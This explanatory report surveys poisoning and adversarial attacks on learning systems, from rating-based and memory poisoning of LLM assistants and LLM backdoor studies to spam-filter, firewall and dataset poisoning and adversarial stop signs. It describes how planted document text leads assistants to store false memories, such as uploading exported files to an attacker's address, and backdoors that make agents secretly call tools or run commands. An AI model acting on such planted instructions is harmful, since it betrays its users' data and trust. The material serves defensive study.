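The developer could instead give every message equal weight. After 10,000 honest messages, 100 hostile ones would then move the estimate by only 1%. But if the public changed its mind about the film, the bot would need another 10,000 messages to get halfway to the new opinion, compared with 69 under the first rule. Making a bot learn faster from its users also lets attackers change it faster, unless it can tell them apart from honest users.

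### Training on users' ratings

Providers of large language models often collect users' ratings, usually a thumbs up or down, and train on them periodically. An attacker here looks much weaker than one who can put text straight into the training data, because the model writes the answers and the user only votes on them. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found a way round this. They wanted a model to believe in the "wag", an animal they had invented:

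1. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a false statement about wags on heads, or with a denial that wags exist on tails. The attacker then adds the ordinary question, "What is a wag?"
2. The attacker upvotes the false statement when it appears and downvotes the denial.
3. The provider trains the model on these ratings along with everyone else's.
4. Another user later asks about wags, with no mention of a coin.

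The coin is there because training can only reinforce an answer that the model has given. The false statement therefore has to come up fairly often, but if it came up every time, its probability couldn't rise. GPT-5 gave it in 43% of trials, close to the ideal 50%.

The training method in the main experiments, KTO, compares the model with a fixed copy of itself from before the update. For a prompt x and answer y, it computes

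r = log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is the copy. It then reduces 1 − σ(fβ(r − z)), with f = 1 for an upvote and −1 for a downvote. The function σ is the same one that turns a sum into a probability in logistic regression, β controls how sharply the loss responds, and z is a baseline for how far the model has moved overall. An upvote therefore makes the answer more likely and a downvote makes it less likely. Whether the answer is true doesn't enter the formula.

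Hillel and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 simulated the attacker's and the rest came from a public collection. When the model had to choose between two statements about wags, training raised the rate at which it picked the false one from 5% to 65%, or to 51% if the attacker left out the ordinary question. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a provider checking overall quality would have seen nothing wrong. An attacker with direct access to the training data reached 97%, which gives an idea of how much being limited to voting weakens the attack.

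The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With the same 200 examples, it reverted to its original knowledge. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile, only 16% of its answers contained the false claim. Asking the model to choose between two statements can reveal a shift in its preferences that ordinary users would seldom see. Insecure code was the exception, as 60% of the programs the model wrote after the attack left out a check that protects a connection from eavesdroppers. The researchers suggest that making a model prefer something it can already do, such as writing careless code, is easier than teaching it a new fact.

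One attacker is unlikely to supply a tenth of all ratings at a service with millions of users. The researchers argue that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share, a question that also arises with spam filters. In their test with false financial news, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% with none. But both the set of ratings and the models were small. The effect also depends on the training method. With DPO, a common alternative to KTO, they report only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They call this comparable to the KTO results, which overstates the similarity.

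### False memories in an assistant

Many assistants now store notes about a user and consult them in later conversations. Someone who plants a false note can influence those conversations without changing the model's weights. MITRE therefore classifies this as *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, a technique separate from the poisoning of training data.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises earlier demonstrations for assuming that the attacker could write to the memory store or log in as the user. In *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can do neither and never takes part in a conversation. The attacker controls one document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a web page or a shared file. Text in the document leads the assistant to store a false memory, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.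 This memory remains after the conversation ends, when ordinary hidden instructions would lose their effect.

The attack works only if the assistant stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation, and acts on it. To find wording that worked, the researchers had one language model propose templates while another explained why they failed. They then tried the best template on 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs the memory concerned preferences, beliefs or manner, and in 200 it concerned actions, such as how to handle files. The table gives the storage rates for assistants that manage their own memory. Its last column shows how often an assistant acted on a memory about actions after retrieving it for a related task.

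| Model | Stored a memory about preferences or beliefs | Stored a memory about actions | Acted on it when relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Retrieval rarely failed when the later task was related to the memory, and memories about actions were retrieved 94% to 98% of the time. Multiplying the rates for the three stages gives a rough overall success rate of 69% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, close to the 3% to 66% that Pulipaka and colleagues report across the models. When the later task was unrelated, the overall rate was at most 5%. This limits the damage, but it also means a false memory can go unnoticed for months until the subject comes up.

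The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and it planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on each. They chose these attempts from attacks that had already worked, so the results show that the weakness exists in real products but not how common it is. All six models in the table have successors.

Attackers can also poison an agent without using a document. In *MemPoison* (2026), the attacker plants text through seemingly harmless conversation with an agent, and that text resurfaces when a later question contains a trigger. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, the attacker inserts the poison and then does nothing more while the agent carries on with ordinary tasks.

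A poisoned memory normally affects one person's assistant, while hostile ratings affect everyone who uses the model trained on them. But a single exposure is enough to poison a memory, whereas the rating attack took at least a hundred votes and took effect only after the next round of training.

### What the defences cost

Delaying updates gives the developer time to review the data first. If Tay was learning, a version that trained overnight on conversations the staff had reviewed could not have changed its behaviour in an afternoon. It would also have been a day behind on slang and news, a real drawback for a bot meant to sound like a teenager. But delay does little without review. Hillel and colleagues' attack works on models that train only periodically, because the hostile ratings stay in the queue until the next training run. An assistant with memory could similarly ask the user to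 approve each new note, but this is tedious enough that many people would approve everything.

Defenders can instead filter by content. Pulipaka and colleagues tested instructions that told assistants not to form memories from outside documents. With a simple version, GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of the false preferences and beliefs. A version refined by an automatic search cut the rate for Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attacker adapted the wording to the defence. With the simple instructions and markers around untrusted text, Kimi stored about 3% even under the adapted attack, but DeepSeek V4-Pro still stored more than half.

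The researchers checked that assistants with the simple or the refined instructions still saved what users directly asked them to save. A harder case is a user who uploads a doctor's letter and wants the assistant to remember an allergy mentioned in it. An assistant that follows such instructions strictly will not save it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found the same tension across agent designs: those that write and retrieve memories more aggressively are easier to exploit.

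A limit on how much each user can contribute works best against a lone attacker. If a provider counts at most ten ratings per account in each training round, an attacker needs 20 accounts to submit the 200 hostile examples. The operators who allegedly ran thousands of accounts to distil American models could easily do this, and Tay was attacked by many people, each with their own account. The limit also discards most of the contributions from the most active honest users, including specialists whose corrections may be the most valuable.

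When prevention fails, the developer can restore an earlier copy of the model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, withdrawing an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter its users. Nobody had attacked the model, but the company said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. A rollback also erases whatever the model has learned from honest users since the earlier copy was made. If poisoning began on day 3 and the developer notices on day 10, the developer has to work out when it began and then discard a week of learning. An assistant's saved memories are easier to repair if it records where each one came from, because the user can then delete everything that came from one bad document and keep the rest.

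## Spam filters retrained on incoming mail, and how much poisoned data is enough

Microsoft never published how Tay learned, but the workings of some spam filters are public. SpamBayes, a free filter popular in the 2000s, learns by counting words, so anyone can calculate how a poisoned message would change it.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), imagined an organisation that trains SpamBayes on all its incoming mail and retrains it every week or so to keep up with new spam. Anyone who can email the organisation can therefore add to its training data. They assumed that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and that every attack message enters the training set labelled as spam. The attack works even though those labels are correct.

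### The score of a single word

SpamBayes compares how often a word appears in spam with how often it appears in wanted mail. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and wanted messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) the numbers of each that contain the word w. The raw score is

P(w) = [N_S(w) / N_S] / [N_S(w) / N_S + N_H(w) / N_H]

A word scores 1 if it appears only in spam and 0 if it appears only in wanted mail. Suppose "invoice" appears in 100 of 1,000 wanted messages and 5 of 1,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.1), or about 0.05, so "invoice" is good evidence that a message is wanted.

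An attacker now sends 100 spam messages that contain "invoice". The word then appears in 105 of 1,100 spam messages, or 9.5%, and its score rises to 0.0955 / (0.0955 + 0.1), or about 0.49. The attack messages are 100 of the 2,100 training messages, or less than 5%.

Before using a score, SpamBayes pulls it towards a prior belief x, which has the weight of s messages:

f(w) = [s · x + N(w) · P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

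N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, smoothing barely changes the scores for "invoice", because so many messages contain it. It changes the scores of rare words more. A word seen once, in a spam message, has a raw score of 1 but a smoothed score of 0.75.

SpamBayes judges a message by at most 150 words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any word scoring between 0.4 and 0.6. By moving "invoice" to 0.49, the attack has therefore removed evidence that a message is wanted, but it hasn't made the word evidence of spam. That takes 171 attack messages, and no number of them could raise the score above about 0.91, because a tenth of wanted mail still contains the word.

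The scores of rarer words are much easier to raise. If a supplier's name appears in one wanted message and no spam, the same 100 attack messages raise its smoothed score from 0.25 to 0.98.

The filter then combines the scores of a message's n informative words:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

H is the probability that a chi-square variable with 2n degrees of freedom exceeds −2 Σ ln f(w), and S is the same with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w). By default, SpamBayes delivers a message that scores up to 0.15, labels it spam above 0.9, and marks it "unsure" in between. A message with two informative words, each with f(w) = 0.05, scores 0.01. If an attacker raises one of these values to 0.98, the message scores 0.55 and becomes unsure. If the attacker raises both, the message scores 0.998 and the recipient will probably never see it.

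### Attacks with a whole dictionary and with a good guess

An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can send messages containing every word the victim might receive. Nelson and colleagues, who called this a dictionary attack, trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. When each attack message contained the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of wanted mail. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

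A filter that hides a third of wanted mail is worse than no filter, so the user switches it off and receives all the spam. The attacker can therefore succeed without targeting any particular message.

The 1% figure understates the attack because each attack message was as long as a dictionary. Nelson and colleagues report that when attack messages made up 2% of the mail, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. At that level, the attacker controlled about 86% of the training data, measured in words. Even a crude limit on message length would have made this version of the attack much harder.

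The focused attack is harder to notice. For example, a company bidding for a contract could try to get a rival's bid put in the spam folder by sending the customer spam that contains the rival's name, products and staff. The experiment used 20 wanted messages as targets and gave the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word in them. With 300 attack messages added to 5,000 ordinary ones, guessing 30% of the words changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. (The paper gives 300 as 16% of the original mail, but it is 6%.) With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

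With only 20 targets, the percentages are imprecise, and 12 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The experiment still shows that partial knowledge can be enough for an attack to succeed, and guessing would be easier for bids that follow a template.

### Rejecting messages that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before training on it, a defence they called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI:

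1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate.
3. Count how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this five times, and discard the candidate if the average harm is large.

The small training set makes the harm from a single message easy to measure, because one message among 20 has far more influence than one among 10,000. Adding any dictionary message reduced the number of wanted messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while the worst of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A threshold between these values rejected every dictionary message and none of the ordinary ones.

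RONI failed against the focused attack because that attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet, and the 50 test messages are unlikely to resemble it. A defender could add a similar message to the test set, but would have to guess which message the attacker is targeting.

The researchers also tried moving the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" to suit the poisoned scores. The filter then never classified wanted mail as spam, but it marked almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the mail, so users would still have had to sort it themselves.

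### False reports that spam is wanted

Nelson and colleagues' attacker can add messages but can't choose their labels, whereas webmail users can label a message by pressing a "not spam" button. Bursztein (2018), then head of Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages in Gmail as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts of this kind between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

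Relabelling existing messages shifts a word's score with fewer messages than adding new ones, at least in a filter that counts words. Suppose "pills" appears in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 5 of 1,000 wanted ones, for a score of about 0.95. If false reports move 50 of those spam messages into the wanted pile, the word appears in about 5% of each, and its score falls to 0.50. An attacker who could only add correctly labelled messages needed about 100 to neutralise "invoice". Relabelling takes fewer because each false report both removes evidence that the word indicates spam and adds evidence that it doesn't.

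Gmail's spam filter is much harder to poison than this because it combines several classifiers with a record of each sender's reputation. Bursztein doesn't say whether any of the four attempts changed how it classified mail, so they are evidence that attackers try to poison the filter, but not that they succeed.

An earlier paper, *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011), reported the same practice elsewhere. Using four months of votes from a large webmail provider, it found that spammers used networks of hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages. According to the paper, they did this to confuse the filter so that their servers could keep sending for longer.

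Bursztein recommends limiting each user's contribution to the training data, but an attacker with many hijacked accounts can get round this limit too. The other two recommendations don't depend on knowing who voted. The developer can run the new classifier alongside the old one on the same mail and investigate large differences, or refuse to release a classifier that fails on a fixed, carefully checked set of examples. Like RONI, the fixed set catches only the kinds of damage that somebody thought to include.

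### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website. Most look for known attacks, but some learn what normal requests look like and block everything else. For example, such a firewall might accept only digits in a field for a person's age. *WAPP* (2026), a study by the Egyptian security company Cyshield and academic colleagues, tested what happens when attackers contribute to the traffic that such a firewall learns from.

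The researchers used the username field of a deliberately insecure practice website. They trained the rules on 990 harmless requests and some poisoned ones, then sent ten attacks.

| Poisoned share of training requests | Approximate number | Attacks admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2% | 2 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 50% |
| 1% or more | 10 or more | 100% |

The middle rows are averages over three runs. The study assumes that the poisoned requests had already passed the existing firewall without raising an alarm, so the attacker first needs a way past it. But if the firewall misses a malicious request even once, that mistake can become a permanent rule.

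Poison of this kind is also hard to notice. A dictionary attack makes people complain about missing mail, but this poison only makes the rules more permissive. In these tests the poisoned rules blocked no legitimate requests, so users would have had no reason to complain. The rules for a free-text comment field admitted three of the ten attacks even without poison, because ordinary comments contain the same punctuation as those attacks.

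*WAPP* then tested seven signals for deciding which traffic to trust, such as how many different addresses sent similar requests and whether those requests were spread over at least 12 hours. On another set of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned requests, using all seven signals raised the study's measure of resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%. The most useful signal was a frequency floor, which allows a special character in a field only if it appears in at least 90% of the values seen there. With the default defences, the firewall blocked every test attack at poisoning levels up to 10%.

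It also blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames and every legitimate comment in the test. "Great product, arrived on time!" was blocked because only 47% of comments contained a comma, too few for the comma to be on the list of allowed characters. In a separate test on usernames, lowering the required share to 10% let all 43 legitimate names through and still stopped all 13 attacks, but an attacker who could put an apostrophe in a tenth of the training requests would get the apostrophe onto the list. The experiments used test applications, so the exact percentages may not hold on a busy commercial site.

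### When the share matters and when the number does

The frequency floor means an attacker has to supply a large share of all requests to the field, which gets harder as honest traffic grows. Without it, a few requests containing an apostrophe can make the apostrophe acceptable, and extra clean traffic may not undo that.

SpamBayes can behave either way, depending on the word. The table shows smoothed scores, again with x = 0.5 and s = 1, for a common word like "invoice" and for a made-up word that appears in no legitimate message. Half of the unpoisoned mail is spam.

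| Word | Clean messages | Before the attack | After 10 attack messages | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 10% of wanted mail and 0.5% of spam | 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| In 10% of wanted mail and 0.5% of spam | 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| In no clean message | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Over 0.99 |
| In no clean message | 20,000 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Over 0.99 |

Clean mail dilutes an attack only if it contains evidence against what the attacker wants the filter to learn. The common word appears in clean mail, so ten times as much clean mail means the attacker needs ten times as many messages, and the attack's share of the training mail matters. The made-up word never appears in clean mail, so P(w) is 1 whatever the values of N_S and N_H, and the smoothed score depends only on how many attack messages contain the word.

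Large neural networks don't count words, so this arithmetic can't predict how they will respond to poisoned data. But it suggests that attacks built around a rare phrase might not weaken as training sets grow.

### Buying a place in the training data

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could somehow alter the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could do this. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of those addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to serve a different picture under the old caption.

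At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million images. Researchers tested such an attack by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy and training a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave one chosen picture the wrong label they had chosen for it. Controlling those 1,000 images in the real dataset would have cost an attacker up to $1,000, because the images had to have suitable captions.

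Their other method used Wikipedia. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but developers train models on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia at the time produced twice a month in a predictable order. An attacker who knew when the snapshot would reach an article could edit the article just before, so that the snapshot saved the edit before volunteers reversed it.

Carlini and colleagues searched two image collections for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain trick and found none. They recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and six of the ten datasets they had examined adopted it. But harmless changes also alter the hash. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures had changed noticeably since its release, and a strict check would discard all of them, although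 the researchers saw nothing malicious in the sample they inspected.

### 250 documents and a trigger

The dictionary attack causes widespread errors, which users soon notice. A backdoor affects the model's output only when the input contains its trigger, such as an odd phrase, so a developer can test the model on thousands of ordinary inputs and find nothing wrong.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether backdoors in language models become harder to plant as training sets grow. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, usually on about 20 tokens of text per weight. The largest was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

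The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They counted the attack as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was about 22 times smaller.

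Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

The experiments support a narrower claim than the common summary that 250 documents can poison a model of any size. The backdoor made models produce random text after a trigger, which is a nuisance and perhaps the easiest behaviour to plant. The largest model was small by current standards, and the researchers didn't test whether this backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

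Two studies from autumn 2026 suggest that planting more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call a tool. In 161 runs, the attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and it succeeded often only with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again predicted success better than their share of the data, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold.

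Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor during a model's initial training that makes the finished agent run an attacker's command. The backdoor survived all the later training, which was clean, resolving a question Souly and colleagues had left open. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. But when the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the trigger worked on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. They kept the size of the training set fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data, but the results do show that 250 documents isn't a general threshold.

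### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made a poisoning attack work. In those cases, the number of poisoned examples alone did not decide the outcome.

Researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers were lists of numbers with no German. Earlier research had shown that a copy of the same model can still pick up a trait from such data. But a copy fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

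The poisoned share had fallen from 100% to under 5%. Longer training doesn't explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned data, Michael and number lists always appear together, so training can attribute the trait to either, and the number task is the larger feature. Ordinary questions contain no number lists, so a trait tied to them doesn't show. The clean data has number lists without Michael and without the trait, which leaves only the name. A simple regression model gives the fraction of the trait that should appear when a prompt contains the trigger:

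L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The researchers' illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 0.03.

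The formula also limits L according to the number of poisoned examples, n_p. However much clean data the developer adds, L can't exceed 1 / (1 + c/n_p), which is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples and 0.06 for 100. This roughly matches the experiments, in which the model needed about 500 poisoned lists to learn the backdoor even with 100,000 clean ones. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to zero. But a different small model learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data, contrary to the formula's prediction.

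These results conflict less with the 250-document experiment than they seem to. Each of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents started with ordinary text and turned to gibberish only after the trigger, so every document showed the contrast between text with and without the trigger. Clarke and colleagues' lists had no such contrast until the clean data supplied it. Souly and colleagues also always trained their models on plenty of clean text and never tested the poison alone.

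The effect isn't limited to language models. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. The patch then almost always made the network read 0 to 4 as 7, but it made the network misread other digits as 7 in only 9.8% of cases. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised the rate for other digits to 60.5%, so the clean data spread an existing backdoor to new digits.

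The language experiments used two small models and fine-tuning on purpose-built data, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs in the initial training of a large model. But it already undermines the reasonable precaution of training a small model on a batch of data from an unfamiliar supplier and looking for bad behaviour. If the developer trained on that batch alone, the 5,000 number lists would pass the test. RONI does mix each candidate with existing data, but it tests one message at a time, and a single list would have no measurable effect without hundreds of others like it. It would be more informative to train a model on the whole batch together with the clean data the developer plans to use, but the developer would still have to guess that the model should be tested with the name Michael.

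## The altered stop sign: would a real attacker need a subtle change?

An attacker who can't change the training data can still change a finished model's inputs. Someone who wanted to cause a crash would have easier ways to do it than subtly altering a stop sign, but researchers often use this example to justify studying small changes to images. They suggest that a few stickers that people ignore could make a self-driving car mistake the sign for something else and drive on. The stickers in the best-known experiment, however, weren't small changes in the usual sense.

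### Stickers that looked like graffiti

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, ran that experiment. A change computed for a single photograph would probably fail on a street, because distance, angle and light vary, and a camera may not register differences of a few brightness levels. The researchers therefore searched for one pattern δ that worked across many photographs x_i of a stop sign, by minimising

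λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of J(f(x_i + T_i(M · δ)), y*)

The first term keeps the pattern small, and NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The last term is the loss for the label the attacker wants, which here was "Speed Limit 45". T_i turns and scales the pattern to match each photograph. The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, and the researchers shaped it to resemble graffiti.

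They put the resulting black and white stickers on a real sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle. Their classifier labelled every photograph "Speed Limit 45". When they filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the classifier made the same mistake in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

The researchers had built this classifier, so they had its weights. It was a small network that recognized 17 kinds of American sign. They also cropped each picture to the sign by hand, which nobody does for a moving car. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the published pictures and videos through two standard detectors, programs that find objects in a whole scene and then name them. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that a detector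 frames a sign too loosely for the pattern to work. Eykholt and colleagues replied that, with looser, random cropping, their attack still succeeded 70% of the time on average against their classifier, and that an improved version had since fooled a detector.

### A bag over the sign

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, questioned whether anyone would bother with such an attack. The stickers take expertise to make and may not work on the model in a particular car. An attacker could instead cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works against every model, from any distance and in any light.

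Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope when a stop sign is missing. A car that can do this is less vulnerable to stickers on signs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted the value of a classifier that resists tiny changes but misses ordinary signs more often.

One objection is that people notice a fallen sign and put it back up, whereas stickers that affect only machines could stay in place for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that an attacker may benefit from being hard to notice. But the attacker doesn't have to be subtle, and can try something more obvious if a subtle change fails. The stickers in the experiment were plain to see. They covered only part of the sign but changed that part drastically, exceeding the usual limit on the change to each pixel.

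Other popular examples have the same weakness. If a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, a person may review the photograph and read the plate correctly. A spray that overexposes the plate in photographs would defeat both the camera and the reviewer. If a forger alters a cheque so that only a machine reads a larger sum, a bank clerk who looks at it will see the mismatch, so ordinary forgery may work better.

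### Five kinds of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues proposed sorting attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Kind of input | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Alter a given input so slightly that nobody can tell it from the original | The attacks on Inception v3 come close, but they are research demonstrations |
| Content-preserving change | Alter a given input in any way that keeps its content | A pirate crops a stream of a boxing match to get past a copyright filter |
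| Non-suspicious input | Submit anything that a person would take for a real input | Someone banned from a building walks past a face-recognition camera in disguise while guards watch for odd behaviour |
| Content-constrained input | Submit anything that carries the required content or still does its job | A spammer designs an advertising image from scratch, or a criminal rewrites malware that must still run |
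| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate has to show one particular match, while the spammer can use any picture that delivers the advertisement. The marketplace seller can also change the picture, by photographing the knife again in different light or half wrapped in cloth.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. In most of their examples, nobody has the original picture to compare with the altered one. Viewers may even want the attack to succeed, as they do when watching a pirated match.

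The usual limit, ε, is also a poor measure of what people notice. Hardly anyone will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but the shift may change many pixel values by far more than ε. Two altered images can also be the same L2 distance from the original even though one looks almost untouched and the other looks obviously damaged.

### What the standard formula measures

Papers on defences against small changes nearly all report the same quantity, or an equivalent accuracy. In the notation used so far, it is

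E over (x, y) from p of 1[f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y]

Here p is the distribution of ordinary inputs with their true labels, and δ_adv is the change of size at most ε that most increases the loss J(x + δ, y). The bracket is 1 if the classifier gets the altered input wrong and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over p. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen input lies within ε of a mistake. Researchers often call this "adversarial robustness", although it is an error rate. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this number. For the best CIFAR-10 model, this error rate is at least 26.29%.

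The formula takes the worst change to each starting picture and averages the results. This fits an attacker, such as the pirate, who must use one particular picture and keeps any changes within ε, but not a seller who has forty photographs of knives and needs only one to pass. It also doesn't account for larger changes, repeated attempts or the cost of the attack.

### An attack that changes nothing

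The test set attack relies on the attacker being free to choose the starting input. In the simplest version, the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. For example, they could find a stop sign that cars already tend to miss.

An attacker who can try repeatedly does much better. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) works through an example in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model makes a mistake, then sends that input again and again. If the model's ordinary error rate is r, finding a mistake takes 1/r attempts on average, or 50 attempts when r = 2%. If the attacker can send 10,000 inputs and repeats the mistake for the rest of them, the total error rate is 99.51%. To keep the total down to 5%, the model would need an ordinary error rate of about 1 in 10,000. Goodfellow thinks this is unachievable for many tasks, because some inputs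 are ambiguous even to an ideal classifier.

Adversarial training doesn't stop this attack and can make it easier. In the earlier CIFAR-10 table, the ordinary model misclassifies 5.22% of unaltered images and Bartoldson and colleagues' robust model 6.32%, so the attacker would need about 19 attempts on average against the ordinary model and 16 against the robust one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that if a defence increases errors on unaltered inputs, researchers should assume it makes the system less secure unless they can show why the trade is worthwhile.

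People run a version of this attack for fun. Gilmer and colleagues collected pictures that Twitter users had posted after fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a photo shows a hot dog. The pictures that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably knew nothing about the app's model.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors and a co-inventor of the fast gradient sign method, disagreed with part of this argument in a subsection of the same paper. He pointed out that ordinary test images don't represent what a deployed model will face either. Security depends on whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models. The fast gradient sign method tries only one altered version of each photograph, a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet it usually finds a mistake. An easily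 found error can therefore be more dangerous than many obscure ones.

On this view, whether to accept lower accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on how often attackers appear. Goodfellow cites a comparison of three ImageNet models in which one robust model was a better choice than an undefended one only if at least 7.1% of its inputs came from attackers. A different kind of attack would give a different threshold.

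Goodfellow's 2019 paper also argues that reducing ordinary errors only delays the test set attack. It proposes a model that keeps changing after deployment, so that a mistake found today may be gone tomorrow. Randomizing the model's answers doesn't solve the problem, because if the model gets some input wrong 60% of the time, an attacker can look for that input and keep sending it.

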